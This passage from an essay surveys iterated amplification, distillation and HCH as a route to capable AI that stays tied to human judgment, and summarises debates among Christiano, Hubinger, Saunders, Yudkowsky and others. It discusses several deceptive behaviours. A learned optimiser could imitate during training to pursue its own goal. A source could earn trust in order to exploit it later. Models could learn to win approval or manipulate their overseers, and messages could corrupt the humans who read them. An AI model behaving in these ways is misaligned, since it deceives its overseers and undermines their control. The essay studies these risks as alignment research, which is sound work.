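# Amplifying and distilling imitators of humans as a route to more capable AI that stays imitative

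## How iterated amplification works and what staying imitative means

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that are too hard for any single person, with human judgment as the only source of the training signal. Paul Christiano, who researched it at OpenAI, developed the idea in essays from the mid-2010s onwards. The method alternates two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of a model that already imitates people. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the same answers on its own, quickly and with less computation. Copies of the new model then help the person in the next round. Many writers call the procedure iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

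Iterated amplification is a response to a problem with plain imitation. An imitator is a model trained to output what a particular person would output in the same situation. Its appeal is that a model that copies decent behaviour closely enough should behave decently. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) accept this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, but list several drawbacks. Demonstrations have to come from experts, who are expensive. Much expert work rests on intuition and on analogies between distant fields, and little of that shows in what the expert does. Above all, even a perfect imitator does no better than the person it copies. Where imitation has produced superhuman performance, the gain has typically come from running human sequences of actions faster and with fewer mistakes. Leike and colleagues therefore doubt that imitation can compete in the long run, but they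 see it as a possible "stepping stone" because imitators could work as research assistants on some other way of building safe and capable systems.

Imitating a person yields a system roughly as capable as that person, so developers who want more have two options. They can train the system differently, most obviously by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results regardless of the steps that produced them. Game-playing programs trained this way find moves no expert would recommend, but they also find and exploit bugs in the scoring. The second option, which iterated amplification takes, is to keep training by imitation but to imitate something better than a person that still consists of human judgment.

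### The loop

Ajeya Cotra, in a summary of Christiano's scheme, illustrates the loop with a personal assistant. Developers train a first model to copy a person doing the job: reading instructions, writing emails, finding a time for a meeting. The model has no skill that the person lacks, but it runs much faster, and the person can start many copies of it at once. So the person now gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the client's lunch and a third the client's budget, and puts the results together. This team is slower and dearer than a single copy, and its decisions are better. The developers then train a second model to reproduce the team's decisions directly, and the person goes back to work with copies of the second model. With H for the person and A[n] for the model after n rounds, one round is

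A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here Amplify(H, A[n]) is the person working with many copies of A[n], and Distill means training one fast model to reproduce what that team produces. The team is the teacher, and the new model is the student. A generation is one round of amplification and distillation, together with the resulting model.

The formula leaves both operations unspecified. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) specifies them for question answering. H receives a question, poses a sub-question, reads the model's answer, poses another, and after a fixed number of sub-questions writes an answer to the original question. Splitting a question this way is called decomposition. The student then learns by ordinary supervised learning from questions paired with the team's final answers. Because human time is scarce, a second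 model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

At the start the student answers at random and H gets no use out of it. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and the student learns to copy those answers. Once it can, H does slightly better on slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and the student learns these too. At every point the team is a little more capable than the student alone, and the student chases a moving target. (In this implementation everything runs in parallel, without clean rounds. The generations in the formula are a convenience for thinking about it.)

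Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification can be very inefficient and still work, since a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy still gives the student something to learn. The harder requirement is that H must supply the standard for a good answer, because there is no outside measure. That standard exists only in how H splits questions and weighs the replies, which for most interesting questions involves value judgments as well as facts. The 2018 experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of H, so they don't show whether people can do this part.

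### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had already used a similar loop to reach a superhuman level at the board game Go without studying human games. Cotra builds her summary around this comparison, which Christiano also draws in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The program learns two functions: p, which predicts the move it will settle on, and v, which predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to guide its exploration of possible continuations. Training then adjusts p towards the outcome of the search, so that p can quickly predict what the search took longer to find. A better p makes the next search stronger, and the process continues towards a fixed point, where searching no longer changes what p would have picked. The search corresponds to amplification, and training p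 corresponds to distillation.

The analogy is good for the mechanics but poor for nearly everything else at issue here. Every game of Go ends with a winner, and v learns from that result, which keeps p from drifting away from moves that actually win. When a commenter raised this, paulfchristiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Christiano and colleagues also say that the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration, the family of algorithms that includes AlphaGo Zero, is that theirs has no external objective.

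The amplifier also differs. Tree search is a short algorithm that people understand, and a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) begins its account of AlphaGo with this point. Nobody has that kind of understanding of how a person splits up a question about economic policy.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people usually judge a Go program on a single axis, without distinguishing how capable it is from whether it pursues the right aim. That distinction is central to iterated amplification. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can become much more capable by copying an amplified version of itself. It does not show whether a tie to human judgment would survive that process, because AlphaGo Zero had no such tie.

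### A tree of 1,111 hours, and HCH

Suppose distillation is perfect, so the student always answers exactly as its teacher would. What is the student then a copy of?

Christiano and colleagues discuss the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Suppose each person working on it has one hour and can pass on ten sub-questions. The person at the top asks ten people about matters such as construction costs, risks, and which riders each design would serve badly. Each of those ten spends an hour on their question and passes on ten narrower ones. The hundred people who receive those do the same, and the thousand at the bottom answer without asking anybody. The total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of human work, which would take one person a little over six months full-time, although nobody in the tree works for more than an hour.

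Iterated amplification builds this tree from the bottom up, without assembling 1,111 people. The starting model imitates what one person does in an hour. In the first round, a person works for an hour and makes ten calls to this model, so the team's answer represents 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 hours of work. The student then learns to give that answer in a single call. The next team's answer represents 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours, and the one after that 1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111. In each round, a real person works for one hour per question, and models do the rest of the work.

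The third student must then produce in one call an answer that would take the tree 1,111 hours. Its predecessor could already give 111-hour answers, so the new model has to do in one call what took ten calls to the old model and an hour of human thought. Every further round requires the same again. We cannot tell from the tree's arithmetic whether distillation can keep achieving this.

If the levels continue without end, the result is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a note that first appeared in January 2016, defines it using a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. In terms of the loop, HCH is a model M for which M = Amplify(H, M), so one more perfect round would not change it.

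Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the loop imitative amplification when the student simply copies the team. He notes that it reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite training data, model size and training time. HCH is thus a standard for measuring real systems. paulfchristiano also defines a version of HCH that could be built, in which an actual prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting P's own predictions of the same kind. This system can never be more capable than P, and he suspected it would be less capable.

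People disagree a great deal about how much HCH could do and whether anyone should trust it. One commenter asked about a tree with ten levels in which each person makes ten queries and works for one day, which comes to 1.1 billion person-days, or about three million years. paulfchristiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic.

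### The imitation loss

Distillation by imitation needs a number that falls as the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's. For a question q, let T(a|q) be the probability that the teacher gives the answer a, and S(a|q) the probability that the student gives it. The developers draw questions, collect the teacher's answers, and adjust the student so as to lower the average of −log S(a|q) over those answers. This average is the imitation loss. It equals a term that depends on the teacher alone (how much the teacher's own answers vary) plus the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

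KL(T‖S) = Σₐ T(a|q) · log( T(a|q) / S(a|q) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the teacher answers yes 80% of the time and the student 50%, the divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or what its consequences are, so a student that corrects the teacher's mistake gets a higher loss than one that copies it. The loss is also averaged over only the questions that the developers sampled, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the student will match the teacher on other kinds of questions.

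### Three senses of "imitative"

People who hope that such a system will "stay imitative" can mean quite different things, and much disagreement about the scheme comes from switching between these meanings. They all care about anchoring, which is whether one can still trace a model's output to judgments that the imitated humans made or would make.

In the weakest sense, a system is imitative if its training loss rewards only copying. An advantage of this definition is that developers can check whether a system meets it by reading their own code. Even this definition excludes approval-based amplification, which trains the student to produce what the amplified human rates highly.

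In a stronger sense, a model stays imitative if its output matches what the human tree would have produced. Most people want this from the scheme, but nobody can check it directly once the tree is too large to run.

In the strongest sense, a model stays imitative only if all the searching and planning that leads to an answer happens in steps a person might take. Leike and colleagues describe a form of training that aims at this, in which a model imitates an expert's reasoning as well as their conclusions. For example, to estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the model combines the answers to smaller questions about the population, how many pineapples a Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them. They expect such a system to be easier to interpret and trust than one that learns from rewards alone, but think it may be too expensive to compete with it.

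A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A model trained purely by copying may answer an unfamiliar question in a way that no human tree would, so its output can fail to be imitative even though its training was. A model trained for approval might, in principle, end up giving exactly the answers that the tree would give. A system that works through human-like sub-questions can still get a bad sub-answer at the bottom of the tree and carry the error all the way up.

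The most important gap is between the student's output and how it produces that output, because the standard version of the scheme creates this gap on purpose. Christiano and colleagues hope for a student that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of H, but they say its actual procedure will generally not mirror the structure used in training. Developers use the decomposition to produce training data, then discard it. The student may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, and the researchers consider this flexibility important because solving the pieces one by one can be much less efficient. That seems right, since a student that faithfully carried out 1,111 hours of human steps would save almost no computation. But it means that even when distillation works as designed, the student becomes faster by no longer being "imitative" in the strongest sense.

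Hubinger's case for the scheme shows how easily the senses of "imitative" can be confused. He writes that because the limit, HCH, consists entirely of humans, one can hope that all the "optimization power" comes from them. The trained model needs a separate condition, and he proposes that it should choose its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and never by what the output will cause. The imitation loss does not guarantee this, because a learned optimiser (a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal) could imitate perfectly throughout training as a means to that goal.

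Even if every step were human-like, the system as a whole might not be aligned. The critique from MIRI describes a hypothetical tree whose members jointly carry out an advanced optimisation method that none of them understands. None of them can tell whether the whole tree is using the method for good or ill, and none has judged the plan it produces. The critique therefore rejects the general premise that a system composed of aligned parts must itself be aligned, and calls for a narrower premise that is true.

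### One large handoff or many small ones

A handoff here is the point at which people start relying on a system whose judgment they can neither check themselves nor trace back to human judgment. Outcome-based training leads to a single large handoff, from people with ordinary abilities to a system that learned from results and may be far more capable than they are. If the system's aims are slightly off, people have to notice despite that gap in ability. Using imitation only as a "stepping stone" delays the handoff and gives people better assistants for it, but doesn't avoid it.

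Iterated amplification, if it worked, would build more capable AI through a series of steps of the same kind. In each round, the overseer is a person working with many copies of the last model. The new model learns to reproduce what that team already does, so the team evaluates a faster version of itself rather than an unfamiliar system. Because every round has the same form, an argument that one round preserves anchoring would apply to all of them. Leike and colleagues compare their own variant of the scheme, which uses rewards instead of imitation, to mathematical induction, on the condition that the errors of one generation do not grow in the next. They leave open whether developers can meet that condition, for instance by training agents to look for one another's mistakes.

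This condition is hard to meet. If each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving the tie to human judgment, the chance that the tie survived would be about 90% after ten rounds and about 37% after a hundred. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, since a flaw in the distillation procedure would recur in every round.

The steps also differ more than the formula suggests. People can check the answers by doing the work themselves only in the first rounds. The share of the work done by living people also shrinks, to one hour in 1,111 in the transit example, and Hubinger notes that the model can replace the person on some fraction of the questions with effectively the same result. By then, almost all of the anchoring depends on what people would have said.

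The overseer also isn't automatically stronger than the student. The team is always at least as strong as the targets the student copied, Hubinger argues, but a student that compresses the team's work well enough could be stronger than those targets. The method needs considerable compression, because without it the method would use too many resources to be competitive.

According to Cotra's summary, the series can reach its end only if three conditions hold. Distillation must keep the student faithful to its teacher. Amplification must not introduce aims of its own when it combines faithful copies. And some people, given enough time, memory and assistants like themselves, must be able to eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. If no such people exist, the tree itself is limited in what it can solve, and even perfect distillation would only bring the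 student up to that limit.

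## The theory of an ideal tree of consulted humans

How high that limit lies is a question about HCH, and it can be studied separately from distillation by assuming that every student copies its teacher perfectly and that the tree of people can grow as deep as a question requires. We can then ask how much the tree could work out, and whether the answer at the top would still be human judgment or only something that people had passed along. These two questions are in tension, because the proofs that HCH can work out the most leave the people in it almost nothing to judge.

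### Deciding a formula by asking two children

Theorists measure the tree's reach in complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with the size of the problem. A useful test case is the quantified Boolean formula. This is a claim about variables that can each be true or false, where every variable comes with either "there is a value such that" (∃) or "for every value" (∀). For example:

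∃x ∀y: (x or y) and (x or not y)

The formula claims that one can choose x so that the expression after the colon holds whatever y turns out to be.

The person at the top of a seven-person tree can delegate this by asking one child about the formula with x set to true and another about the formula with x set to false. Since x comes with "there is", she answers yes if at least one child does. Each child deals with y in the same way, except that y comes with "for every", so they answer yes only if both of their own children do. The four people at the bottom have no variables left and evaluate the expression. It holds for both values of y when x is true and fails for both when x is false, so the first child reports yes, the second reports no, and the person at the top answers yes.

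A formula with n variables takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, which for 50 variables is more than two quadrillion, but each person only writes out the formula twice and combines two one-word replies. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Any problem in PSPACE can be quickly translated into a formula of this kind. So if H can handle simple problems in P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time, HCH can handle anything in PSPACE. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

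Hubinger reached the same class, PSPACE, by a different route in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He treats H as a procedure that can solve any problem in P and can put questions to an arbitrarily powerful model M. A training scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which any model with the best possible loss answers correctly. Plain imitation accesses P. For amplification, H's strategy is to run a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head moves along a tape and rewrites symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Each person receives the machine's state and its whole tape, uses the table to carry out one step, and hands the result to the next person. When the machine halts, the answer is passed back up the chain. Everyone has to read and copy the tape, so it can't grow beyond polynomial length, which restricts the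 proof to PSPACE.

His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends amplification to EXP, the class of problems that computers can solve in exponential time, without making the messages any longer. People in this tree ask about one square of the tape at a time, instead of seeing and passing on the whole tape. Each question asks which symbol lies j squares from the head after i steps, and a person can answer it from a few questions about step i − 1. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take longer than the age of the universe on any existing computer, but its step numbers have at most 31 digits, so each question fits on a line.

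Both proofs concern what Hubinger calls weak HCH, where people exchange ordinary text. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers, which refer to text of any length that the recipient can pass on unread or open a piece at a time. If the tape is stored behind pointers, each step takes the same effort however long the tape is. The tree can then run any machine that is certain to halt, so it can solve every problem that an algorithm can decide (the class R). All these results are lower bounds, so better strategies might exist for the weak version too.

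### What the proofs assume about people

This is not a forecast of what actual people could do. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that he could solve any SAT logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT is a standard example of a hard problem, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas a person has limited time. Another commenter said that much of what people want from powerful AI has little to do with exponential computation. If nobody has yet found a good method for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine, the obstacle may be that nobody has written the program.

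The perfectly trained model is also an idealisation. One participant in the same discussion argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P. If so, nobody can build a perfectly trained model, because it would solve such problems, and safety arguments about it don't automatically carry over to the models that people can build. Hubinger accepted the gist of this but denied that it was bad news for the scheme. He said that one needs additional guarantees that hold away from the optimum. He described the proofs as something like analogies, useful for getting a sense of how powerful a proposal is in theory.

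The most awkward assumption for anchoring is about what the people do. In the Turing machine proofs, they look up entries in a table. The verdict depends on the table, and it would be the same if the people were kind, cruel or replaced by a machine. One can trace the output to human judgments only in the limited sense that people judged which row applied. The formula tree is a little better, since a person can at least see why "one of them said yes" is the right way to combine the replies, but it contains no value judgments either.

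Hubinger's argument that HCH would be safe assumes that developers can tell the humans not to run arbitrary Turing machines. That instruction is sensible, but it forbids the strategies that the proofs for EXP and R rely on. So nobody can cite the proofs to show that a tree is powerful and the instruction to show that the same tree is safe. Complexity theory leaves open how far people would get if they reasoned only in ways they understood.

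### Whether insight comes apart into steps

People who doubt that they would get very far often point to insight. A mathematician may see an answer without being able to say how, and there is then no obvious sub-question to delegate. In 2019 Alex Zhu made the doubt concrete with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*

Christiano hopes that HCH is "ascription universal", meaning roughly that HCH knows whatever a sufficiently smaller computation knows. He wants this because an overseer who knows less than the student can't tell what the student is doing. To be universal, HCH would have to match a theorem-proving AI that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu thought explicit verbal reasoning could check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have by now proved nearly all of them, but he saw no reason to think it could have produced them.

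One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle. The houses on a street have numbers from 1 to n, where n lies between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan is said to have answered at once with a continued fraction that covered every solution. But the steps are not hard to write down. The numbers below x sum to x(x − 1)/2, and those above it to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, and multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

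(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. In the given range, the solution is n = 288 and x = 204.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* used this reduction to argue that people exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight, since an experienced mathematician might spot Pell's equation within a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Ramanujan had even written in a notebook, years before his famous remark about 1729, that it is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways.

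This explains some of the mystery but leaves some doubt. The same commenter attributes the speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours a mathematician spends in one area. A person in HCH has an hour or perhaps a day, and she loses whatever she learns unless she writes it into a message. So either H must already have the expertise, or the tree must rebuild it in writing for every question. Hubinger notes that decomposition needs to work only for the kind of person who would supply the training data. He also accepts that the scheme will fail to compete if important tasks require flashes of insight that trees of people can't replicate.

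Christiano instead replies that HCH doesn't need to take an intuition apart if it can verify that the intuition works. A person in the tree can check how often a source of hunches has been right and rely on it accordingly. More work is needed only if the hunches also suggest things that nobody can check. Even then, the person can weigh the hypothesis that the source is right in general against the hypothesis that it is right only where people can check. Christiano acknowledges that the hard case is a source that tells the truth to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later.

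An objector replied that this could leave the two hypotheses almost equally likely. That seems correct, because both predict the same track record, so the record can't shift the odds between them. Someone who began at 51 to 49 will stay there after a million correct answers. The alternative is to understand how the source works internally. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover, and he doubted that it could do so without a lot of compute. Christiano had assumed that HCH needs only a modest multiple of the compute used by the algorithm it is meant to match, but disentangling an opaque algorithm could take vastly more.

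Christiano agreed that the definition of universality was fuzzy and called it one of the most important places for further work, and the exchange ended there. Further argument probably can't add much, and the research organisation Ought was already testing how well real people could split up hard problems.

### Errors and votes

Even if every problem can be broken into smaller ones, the tree multiplies opportunities for error, because a perfect copy of a person still makes that person's mistakes. If an answer draws on 1,000 calls and each is correct with probability 0.999, the probability that all are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Any errors added by training would lower this further. Many wrong sub-answers will be harmless, since a parent may notice them or not need them, but a single one near the top could still make the final answer wrong.

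The natural remedy is to ask several copies and take the majority answer. If each copy errs 10% of the time, a majority of three errs with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Christiano calls the general idea reliability amplification. Adding helpers makes the team more capable, but it also makes it more likely that one of them misbehaves, so each round needs a second operation in which copies cross-check one another and bring the failure rate back down.

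The number of copies needed to hold errors down by majority vote depends on the size of the tree. Suppose, pessimistically, that one bad call out of 1,000 spoils the whole answer, and that each copy starts with an error rate of 0.1%. If three copies vote on every call, the team's answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If the next student inherits that rate, its team is wrong 2.6% of the time, and the team after that 87% of the time. With five copies voting, the error rate falls to about one in 100,000 after the first round and keeps falling. Voting can therefore hold errors down indefinitely if the initial error rate is low enough for the number of votes.

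All of this depends on the copies making their mistakes independently, which is not guaranteed when they are copies of the same model. Suppose that 5% of questions fool every copy, and that on the rest each copy errs independently, often enough to bring its total error rate to 10%. A majority of three then errs 5.8% of the time, rather than the 2.8% it would if all errors were independent, and adding more voters cannot bring the rate below 5%. If H always misunderstands a certain kind of statistical argument, every copy of H will misunderstand it too. Voting also works best on short answers. If three people write three different reports on a transit system, there is no majority, so somebody has to choose between the reports and may choose wrongly.

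### Messages that mislead

Errors become much more dangerous when something in a message causes them. William Saunders warns in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that some input might corrupt whoever reads it, such as a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or something that exploits a quirk of human perception. The corrupted person could then write messages that corrupt others. An attacker might plant such an input, or one person in a very large tree might come across it by chance. Since the people in HCH are copies of one another, an input that corrupts one of them will probably also corrupt those who check the answer.

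*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) compares H at the head of a powerful team to a king with all-seeing ministers. H can't examine the facts directly, so H relies on the team to summarise them and to predict what each policy would do. A summary in which every sentence is true could lead H to almost any decision, depending on how it is phrased. If the helpers share a bias, they will in effect make the choice themselves, even without malice or coordination, and H will sincerely endorse it.

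Christiano's proposed defence is security amplification, which reduces how much each person sees. It assumes that harmful inputs are rare and complicated, so sufficiently short messages contain none. A person asked to explain why the Roman Empire succeeded would see the question and a few brief replies. Other people would each read only a fragment of the sources.

In what Saunders calls low-bandwidth oversight, the person accepts only messages from a fixed, finite set, but can forward other material without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converts these sizes to messages of about 10 and 38 words of typical English, or 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

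Such a small set is attractive for anchoring. At one minute per message, people could work through all 10⁸ messages in about 1.7 million hours, or some 800 working years. That is expensive but possible, and afterwards every judgment in the tree would be one that a real person had made and others could inspect. But Saunders argues that if one can write down what H does with every message, a lookup table can replace H, so anyone who doubts that a lookup table consulted many times could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth HCH could do it.

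The tree loses whatever people know only when they see the whole input. Someone who reads a sentence a few words at a time translates it badly, and Christiano accepts that the tree would be worse than a person at some such tasks. He thinks it could learn to use human translators safely instead. For images, he was encouraged by a game he had played three times, in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends that claim by citing the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He believed that an honest debater could win this game quite easily, and therefore that the tree could classify images.

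Even if he is right, the process has little in common with how a person recognises a cat. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that instead of from how humans already reason. People would have to do this for philosophical questions as well, where nobody has written down a reliable method.

With high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as she can. This keeps far more of her common sense and judgment in the system, but it also exposes her to any persuasive or harmful text that fits into a day's reading, and the risk grows with the number of copies. Saunders understood Christiano to think that such a tree would probably become misaligned after enough rounds, although specially training the distilled model for worst-case behaviour might prevent this. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks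 the high-bandwidth version is necessary and doubts that the low-bandwidth one could do very much. A commenter on his argument similarly found it unclear how people who see so little could do anything complicated without running a Turing machine.

Saunders ended up more nervous about the scheme than before. He suggested that people find it plausible because they imagine the high-bandwidth version, and that they also count Christiano's optimism in its favour, although that optimism was mostly about the low-bandwidth version.

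### Where the tree's aims come from

A tree could resist errors and attacks and still pursue something that nobody in it wants. Hubinger hopes to rule this out by ensuring that all the optimisation in HCH, meaning the search for options that do well by some standard, comes from humans. He argues that developers control what the humans do, so they should be able to ensure that the optimisation comes from people rather than from "memetic selection". In memetic selection, some ideas spread through the tree because they are catchy or persuasive, and the tree comes to favour them without anybody having decided that it should.

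Even a reasonable way of working can start such a selection. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives an example in which H asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. The next model learns to imitate the output of this procedure, so it learns to produce plans that quickly win H's approval. After a few more rounds, the models may have become very good at winning approval, whether or not their plans are good. Searching for signs of corruption can backfire in the same way, because it favours models that look innocent. The essay also describes a person who distrusts whoever is above her in the tree and, perhaps with the best of motives, has her helpers phrase their answers to steer that person.

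The examples show that having only humans in the tree isn't enough to make HCH safe, though careful instructions could forbid both practices. Critics of Hubinger's argument made the same point about human society, which consists entirely of humans and often does things that no sensible person would choose. Another critic noted that HCH is trivially safe if everyone is told to answer only arithmetic questions. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point, and now argued that if real people receive careful instructions, HCH is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned. That claim is easier to believe, but accepting it means giving up much of what made the scheme attractive.

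Christiano relies on corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. A commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* explains that each model tries to help its user and keep the user in control, without needing a full account of what is good. In a tree, each person would treat whoever asked the question as the user. She would point out doubts, avoid steering the asker, and split her own question in ways that left the asker in charge. If everyone did this, the person at the top would stay in control of the whole tree, and people who noticed a small lapse lower down would want to repair it. The hope is that this attitude tolerates errors better than an explicit model of human values does, because an AI with a slightly wrong model of someone's values has a reason to resist correction, whereas a slightly imperfect willingness to accept correction can still be fixed.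 The commenter added that this advantage might prove illusory on closer inspection.

Whether a tree of corrigible people is itself corrigible depends on how they split up the questions. Saunders gives an example in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A person asked what action the user wants might reasonably divide the question into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Two helpful, corrigible people can answer these questions honestly and still form a combination that isn't corrigible, because the resulting action is optimised for an approximate model of the user, and the user has no opportunity to object.

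So people in the tree would need to know which ways of splitting a question are safe, and in 2018 nobody had a definition of corrigibility precise enough to work that out. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* adds that human preferences are inconsistent and easy to shift, so "keep the user in control" may not always specify a single course of action. Christiano replied in the comments that he could see many possible concerns about corrigibility, but not why inconsistent values in particular would be a problem, and he suspected a misunderstanding. The critic then turned to writing a separate post on the subject.

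### Yudkowsky's bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the criticism in the 2018 MIRI text, and Christiano added replies paragraph by paragraph. The text is their most detailed exchange about whether a tree of people can be both powerful and trustworthy.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large tree would look like before any training compressed it. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another without seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows written rules to produce Chinese sentences that he doesn't understand. When the room orders dinner, the man's own taste in food can't affect the order. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, a person in the tree can apply their decency only to what they understand.

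He made this a testable challenge by naming a specific task. In his hypothetical tree, copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, and who can just about learn algebra in a day, must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method that uses second derivatives to help train neural networks. He chose it because no everyday metaphor conveys it well enough for use in an engineering design. He couldn't see how such people would invent it except by blindly operating some larger algorithm.

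Christiano answered that he had never meant to argue that a whole must be decent because its parts are. He thought misalignment had specific causes, processes that optimise for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that if the people ended up implementing an optimiser with bad aims, "we're back to square one". He thought they disagreed about how far one can decompose intellectual work, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

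This is the kind of narrower premise Yudkowsky had asked for. But it moves the difficulty somewhere hard to inspect, since the people in his example can't recognise a harmful optimisation while carrying one out.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to agreement on where capability comes from. Yudkowsky argued that without an outside verdict like the result of a Go game, amplification can go no further than people would go if they thought for as long as they liked. Christiano agreed, and said that he expects even people who each have little time to converge eventually on good enough answers. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but much less willing to trust people of below-average ability who each live for a day. He wasn't sure that such people would ever invent the wheel, and he expected that if something much cleverer than them formed inside the tree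 and worked to win their approval, it would manipulate them. The length of time that each person works therefore matters a great deal to Yudkowsky. The scheme keeps it short because developers couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a month.

Yudkowsky also explained what he liked about the proposal. Usually one can test whether a system does X but not whether it does only X. A program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals, and a test of its solutions would never reveal this. An exact copy of a person has exactly the properties of that person and nothing hidden besides, so exact imitation would avoid the problem altogether. Christiano agreed, but considered exact imitation implausible and said that his approach didn't rest on it. He planned to have a stronger overseer inspect how the weaker model reaches its outputs, and to search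 separately for situations in which it might behave badly. (Much of the remaining critique concerns how quickly the guarantee disappears when the copy is imperfect.)

Neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky concluded that this approach couldn't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but argued that most would affect any alternative too, and that nobody was claiming the work was finished. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

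### People in unfamiliar situations

In 2018, Wei Dai questioned an assumption that nearly everyone in these debates makes, that H itself is safe. He argued that people acquire their values and judgment in a narrow range of circumstances, and that there is no reason to expect good answers from them far outside it, just as a machine-learning system often fails on inputs unlike its training data. New technologies, sudden power or skilful persuasion might take people outside that range.

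HCH would put people in very unfamiliar circumstances. Each of them would get a question from a stranger who is also a copy of themselves, with an hour to answer it, no colleagues to talk to, and no chance to see how the advice turned out. Some of the questions might concern minds or societies that don't exist yet. A perfect tree would faithfully report what people say under these conditions, but they might not stand by it after thinking about the question for a year, and the imitation loss doesn't measure whether they would. Corrigibility doesn't solve this either, because H has to already want to keep the user in control. The commenter who explained Christiano's idea under *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* remarked that it isn't going to work if H is a religious fanatic.

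Wei Dai also worried that HCH might be much better at some kinds of work than at others, because engineering problems often divide into parts and problems in moral philosophy often don't. A tree might then help people build a new weapon years before it could help them decide what to do with it, even though well-meaning humans gave every answer.

Christiano mostly responds to such worries by narrowing the claim. He wants an AI that tries to do what its operators want, and he acknowledges that even such an AI could contribute to a catastrophe. By that definition, a tree that faithfully reproduces its humans' confusions is a success, and correcting those confusions is a separate problem that still needs to be solved.

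## The theory of copying a teacher stronger than the student

The arguments about HCH leave out distillation. Real students are models of limited size, and each has to copy a teacher more capable than the best model so far. Distillation is therefore the first step where the system can stop reflecting human judgment. This can happen whenever the teacher does things the student can't, even if everyone in the tree is wise and well-meaning.

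### The robot that drops its blocks

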